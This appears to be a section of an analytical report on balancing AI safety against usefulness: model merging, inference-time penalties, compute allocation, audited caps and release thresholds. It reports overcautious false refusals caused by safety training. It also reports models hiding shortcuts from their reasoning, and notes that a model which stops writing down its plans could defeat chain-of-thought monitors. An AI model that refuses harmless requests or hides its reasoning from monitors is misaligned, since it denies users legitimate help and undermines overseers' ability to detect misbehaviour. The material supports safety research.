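The same technique can blend a trained model with the version it started from. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), doing this with an instruction-tuned model can improve both its alignment and its calibration, and so reduce the alignment tax. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested how such blending affects safety. As Gemma and Qwen models received more of their original weights, their scores on a test of toxic text fell to around the original models' level, between about 43% and 60%. Their knowledge of hazardous subjects barely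 changed.

The paper argues that blending adds no risk because the original models are already public, and that a blend is at least as safe as the original. The first argument doesn't apply if a company keeps its original model private. The second is plausible but not guaranteed, because averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, averaging restored much of Qwen's ability to follow instructions, but the model lost 22 points on StrongReject. Projection gave better results on both.

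### Balancing goals when the model runs

Developers can also balance the objectives while the model writes, without changing its weights, which lets them adjust the balance for each user. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies Safe RLHF's penalty on harm at this stage. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus λ × harm score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 8 and a harm score of 3, while a cautious one has a reward of 6 and a harm score of 0. If λ is 0.5, the system picks the detailed answer, which scores 6.5 against 6, but if λ is 1, the detailed answer scores 5 and the system picks the cautious one.

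Chittepu and colleagues set the penalty for harmful responses using a small sample of prompts. Average harm never rises when the penalty does, so a computer can find the right penalty by repeatedly halving the range. Their best version performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. But if real users send more dangerous requests than the sample contained, the penalty will be too low.

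When a method produces a frontier of options with different balances between goals, researchers often score the frontier by its hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area, measured from a chosen reference point, that contains every pair of scores at least one option matches or beats. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and models A, B and C score (90, 50), (68, 68) and (50, 90). A covers 90 × 50 = 4,500, B adds 68 × 18 = 1,224 and C adds 50 × 22 = 1,100, for a total of 6,824. Without B the total is 6,500, so B raises the hypervolume by 324 even though no weighted sum would select it.

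The choice of reference point can change the ranking. With the reference point at (0, 0), a single model at (80, 80) covers an area of 6,400, less than A, B and C cover together. With the reference point at (40, 40), the single model covers 1,600, more than the 1,224 that A, B and C cover together.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) used hypervolume to test a method called CAGE. In CAGE, each goal has its own reward model, which bids for the next words it scores highly. A bid can't exceed the model's score for the word times the weight the user gave that goal. Bids also count against the goal they are made for, which discourages bidding more than necessary. The bids shift the original model's probabilities. For example, if two words are equally likely and one attracts a total bid of 0.1, its probability rises to 73% at the paper's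 settings. The system adjusts the bids until they settle, then moves on to the next word.

When Alpaca-7B was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261.26. The best of three rivals, which combines the weights of separately trained models, had 114.05. CAGE's result is 129% higher, although the paper reports an improvement of more than 200%. With Alpaca-65B, CAGE scored 356.32 and the best rival 262.23. When Chen and colleagues added humour as a third goal in a different test, CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared, at 7.26 against 7.17.

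In the two-goal test, the same pair of reward models supplied the initial rewards and graded the final answers, so an answer that exploited a fault in those models would have scored well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CAGE depends on the quality of its reward models, and independent human grading would be a fairer test.

### Goals that nobody measured

Every method here relies on proxies. A limit, a projection or a separate reward protects only what someone has chosen to measure, and the theorems on omitted goals suggest that training can damage what is left unmeasured.

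Training a model to be safer can make it refuse more harmless requests. Before adding rewards for answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, SAVeR² raised the rate of these false refusals from 4.7% to 47.7%. With those rewards, the rate was 22.3%, still almost five times the original, and the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The researchers found the problem only because they tested for it.

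Monitorability could suffer in the same way. SAVeR² rewards a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and when Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, the model became less likely to mention its shortcuts. A model might learn to write reassuring safety checks without becoming easier to monitor, and high scores for safe-looking reasoning can't rule this out.

Some failures don't show up in ordinary scores. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between people or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. Some looked suitably cautious but didn't address whether the user had authorisation. The set is small and artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about everyday use, but an average of helpfulness and safety scores could easily miss such mistakes.

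Most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main exception is SAVeR², which was also applied to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The training raised that model's score on a test of safe reasoning from 47.1 to 78.4 and lowered its MMLU score from 86.6 to 85.3. The main comparison at that size did not cover mathematics or coding, where smaller models' scores often fall the most.

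A developer can estimate how much training might harm goals it doesn't measure by leaving one goal out of training and testing it afterwards. Sun and colleagues did this with Qwen. When they protected only helpfulness, its SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.94%, close to the 1.57% it reached with no protection. When they also protected truthfulness, the score returned to 3.35%.

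## Dividing compute, research and attention among goals

A better training method can reduce the conflict between goals inside a model, but a company still has to divide its chips, researchers and managers' time among those goals. Economic models of that choice give definite answers only under specific assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. Several groups have proposed limits on the computing power (compute) used for capability research, but no government has enforced one. The evidence on how managers handle several goals comes from ordinary companies, where managers often neglect some of the measures they are given.

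### One company's chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of the company's coding and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

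In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the hazard builds up with every month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research reduces both parts. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

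Gan then looks for better ways to divide the compute while ensuring that customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the shares stay constant, the best rule moves about 10 percentage points of compute from customers to safety, and the risk falls to 58%. Moving more compute early and less later reduces the risk to 51% for the same loss to customers. Under that rule, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and is back to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. Early safety research reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff, and customers lose less when the company takes chips from them early, because it has fewer chips then and its models are weaker.

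If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The approach removes about 49% of the total hazard in both cases, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

The percentages are outputs of a calibrated model, not measurements. Gan took the 75% from an invented example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. At that productivity, safety research with only 5% of compute halves the danger from any given AI model about every eight months. Nobody knows whether real safety research works nearly that well. Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version where the danger continues, the rule with constant shares leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

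### Whether customers or capability research should give up chips

In Gan's model, halving capability research's share of the company's chips lengthens the takeoff by only 4.1 months. The delay is short because research speed depends on the square root of compute, and the company's stock of chips doubles every six months.

Under the best constant rule, moving a chip from capability research to safety removes 25% more hazard than moving one from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends. If customers could use all of those chips at once, taking compute from customers sacrifices less for the same reduction in hazard, but if they could use none of them, taking it from capability research does.

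The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already gets. If it gets more than about 64%, it is the better place to take chips from, however much compute customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. This suggests taking the chips from capability research, though the figure also covers free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

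Researchers also disagree about when slowing down helps most. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that extra time is most useful late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Gan puts the extra safety work early, partly because the productivity of safety research is constant in Gan's model. By Gan's calculation, safety's share relative to customers' could start rising over time only if that productivity grew more than threefold during the takeoff. Growth that large seems possible if AI systems do most of the safety research.

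### Audited accounts and a cap on capability research

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed a way to implement such a division. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would then limit capability research to a fixed share of its computing power. In their example, capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Research that adds little to capability, which includes much safety research, rises from 4% to 11%.

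Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 64% to 15% lengthens an 18-month takeoff by about nine months, reasonably close to Dean and Larsen's estimate. The estimates aren't independent, though, because Dean and Larsen published theirs through the AI Futures Project, which also supplied several of Gan's assumptions.

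No existing agreement goes this far. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising to monitor their models and to let independent auditors check their controls. As Gan points out, the accord does not require the companies to set aside compute for safety.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. It finds "pacing" too vague and would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. The government would encourage a company to move resources to customers or to safety research only if the company crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing anyone down for a danger that never appears, but it requires someone to choose the threshold correctly and notice in time that a company has crossed it.

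### What counts as capability research

A cap on capability research works only if auditors can tell that research from other research. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability towards the cap, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they have no precise definition of capability research. Teaching an agent to notice its own mistakes would therefore count, so the cap discourages research that serves both goals.

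In Gan's model, if a regulator does not know whether safety work speeds up capability research, its fixed rule can leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be under the best rule the regulator could have chosen with that knowledge.

AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the need to distinguish safety research from capability research by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But a company might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Under the proposal, companies would initially spend at least 5% of their compute on this published research, and the minimum would later rise to perhaps 25%.

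### Ways around a cap

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two basic ways to cheat. A company can mislabel the jobs that auditors see, or run forbidden jobs on chips hidden from them. Rules that don't mention compute have the same weakness, since a company told to delay a training run could carry it out on hidden chips. Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and progress could jump when training resumed.

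Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capability, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute assigned to these supposedly non-capability projects were going to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it were a hundredth, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would also have to recognise the project as capability research.

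With further checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. Under Gan's square-root rule, that would make its research about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on compute look "fairly easy to game". A California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, starting in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out a loophole. It exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so companies could do their research with efficient smaller models. They also object that independent checks of the compute figures would not start until 18 months after the cap.

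The exemption treats training compute as a proxy for capability, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why that proxy is getting weaker. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, initial training on large amounts of data took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers now also rely on other methods, such as training a small model on a stronger model's outputs.

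### Competition from abroad

Critics also fear that limits on American companies would let China catch up. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed it conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company spent 64% of its compute on capability research, the American one could match that with about 18% of its own. By this estimate, capping the American company's share at 15% would leave it slightly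 slower than the Chinese company, and capping it at 20% would leave it slightly faster.

The comparison assumes that export controls keep working and that China does not pool its companies' chips. Parrack adds that America's lead in research is worth little if China can steal or copy the models, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Accidents also cause delays. Misconduct by OpenAI's agents led to pauses in training and a cancelled release. A modest cap may still have drawbacks, but it need not end America's lead.

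### Funding several kinds of safety research

Gan's model treats safety research as a single activity, but a funder has to choose among approaches without knowing which will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one of three approaches has a 30% chance of success if it gets the whole budget, and that each has a 20% chance if the budget is divided among them. If the three succeed or fail independently, dividing the budget raises the chance that at least one works from 30% to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Dividing it is a mistake if each approach needs the whole budget to have any chance.

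The benefit also shrinks if the approaches share an assumption. Suppose all three need models to reason in readable text, and there is a 50% chance that future models will. Adding more such approaches then can't raise the chance of success above 50%. A funder would do better to add one that doesn't depend on readable reasoning, even if it looks less promising.

The same problem affects safeguards on a finished model. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, which defeats both 5% of the time. In the remaining 95% of cases, each fails with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. Both then fail in

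0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

of cases. A third safeguard with the same weakness reduces this only to about 5.0%. Cutting the common cause from 5% to 1%, with each safeguard still failing 10% of the time overall, reduces the joint failure rate of the original two to 1.8%. Two monitors that both read a model's chain of thought are an obvious example, because a model that stops writing down its plans can defeat both.

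Companies and funders have proposed portfolios of this kind. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic planned research for three scenarios, in which safety turns out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or impossible to solve in time. In the last case, the research would aim to produce evidence that could persuade the world to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model: training that makes harmful goals less likely, and monitoring and access limits that restrict what the model can do if the training fails.

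In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas of technical safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began the same year with £15 million and also sought ideas from other fields, such as game theory and the theory of computation.

Even a long list of research areas may share the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail. This kind of comparison is more useful to a funder than a count of projects, but the most important common cause of failure may be one that nobody has thought of.

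### Thresholds for releasing a model

When a company decides whether to release a model, it can set a minimum for each goal or add the results for all goals into one score. With a single score, as with weighted sums in training, high capability can make up for poor safety.

Company safety frameworks mostly use thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking cannot be released without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets levels of dangerous capability and requires a review of the safety case before general release. Extra usefulness does not compensate for missing safeguards in either framework.

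Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves, as Anthropic did when it replaced its commitment to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Testing errors also weaken thresholds. Suppose a company allows serious failures in up to 1% of tasks, tests a model on 500 tasks and releases it if no more than five fail. A model with a true failure rate of 1.2% passes about 45% of the time. If the company makes small, ineffective changes and retests the model whenever it fails the test, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 83%. A stricter rule would require 300 new tasks without a serious failure. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test about 5%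 of the time.

If two versions of a model both meet every safety requirement, a company can reasonably choose between them using a combined score for speed, cost and accuracy.

AI Futures Project would combine the different dangers into a single estimate of risk, without letting usefulness offset it. Outside assessors would judge how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Unlike a cap on compute, this would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. Even at that limit, three companies at 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 40% in 17 months. The estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors to lower them.

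### Scorecards and the measures managers ignore

Organizations outside AI have tried to balance several goals with the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It puts financial results beside measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. An AI company could similarly track benchmark scores, incidents, over-refusal and monitorability together, but its managers may not use every measure when they make decisions.

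In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Lipe and Salterio asked 58 business students to evaluate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each scorecard had 16 measures, half common to both divisions and half unique to one. Only the common measures significantly affected the students' evaluations, probably because they make comparison easy. At an AI company, every model has a score on the same coding benchmark, but a safety team may need its own measure for a hazard that only one product creates. Managers comparing teams could easily ignore that measure.

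Experienced managers with real money at stake did not do much better. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) examined a financial services firm whose supervisors set branch managers' bonuses using a scorecard that covered several goals. Supervisors put most of the weight on financial results, changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and ignored some measures that predicted later performance. Branch managers complained of favouritism. The firm eventually abandoned the scorecard and based bonuses on revenue alone.

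*Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2009) gives a more encouraging result. It compared branches of a distribution firm that had scorecard-based team bonuses with branches that did not. The bonuses worked better in branches with more experienced managers. A scorecard may therefore help people who already understand how the goals fit together, but it is a poor substitute for that understanding.

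A fixed formula would stop supervisors from ignoring a measure, but it would bring back the problems of weighted sums. Another remedy is to make evaluators explain their judgments. In a later experiment, Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) found that people used the unique measures more when they had to justify their evaluations to a superior, or when an outside party had vouched for the scorecard. An AI company could require decision-makers to give a written reason for each safety figure they override in a release decision.

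### When developers buy safety efficiently

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how managers who do look at every measure might choose safety precautions. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it uses this "safety budget" on the precautions that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent precautions that sacrifice less usefulness, which moves the Pareto frontier outwards, or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice.

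With invented numbers, suppose a developer is willing to give up 10 points of usefulness:

| Precaution | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Popular with outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents' actions | 4 | 8 | No |
| Limiting what agents can access | 6 | 9 | No |
| A public pledge to refuse more requests | 5 | 2 | Yes |

An efficient developer chooses the first two and removes 17 points of risk. If it also has to satisfy outsiders who insist on the pledge, it has 5 points left, which is enough only for monitoring, and it removes 10 points of risk in total.

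Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the essay, thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. The other cares less about the risk but will make limited concessions, for example to stop valued employees from leaving. If those employees understand the risks, they can ask for the precautions that do the most good.

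Under the model, capability research can increase a developer's safety budget, because a developer with a larger lead gains less from going even faster and can give up more for safety. Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker than it first appears, since discoveries spread to rivals through products, new employees, conversation and hacking.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them while giving up the least, which may do little for safety. A larger "safety budget" could go entirely to precautions like the pledge in the table. Redwood Research therefore recommends asking for specific precautions that outsiders can verify, and judging those precautions partly by how likely a company is to agree to them.

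In principle, a legal limit on total risk would make developers choose efficiently again, because only real reductions in risk would count. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to impose a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would take much more drastic action than setting a limit. If a company is found to meet such a limit, he would suspect the risk assessment before concluding that the company was safe.
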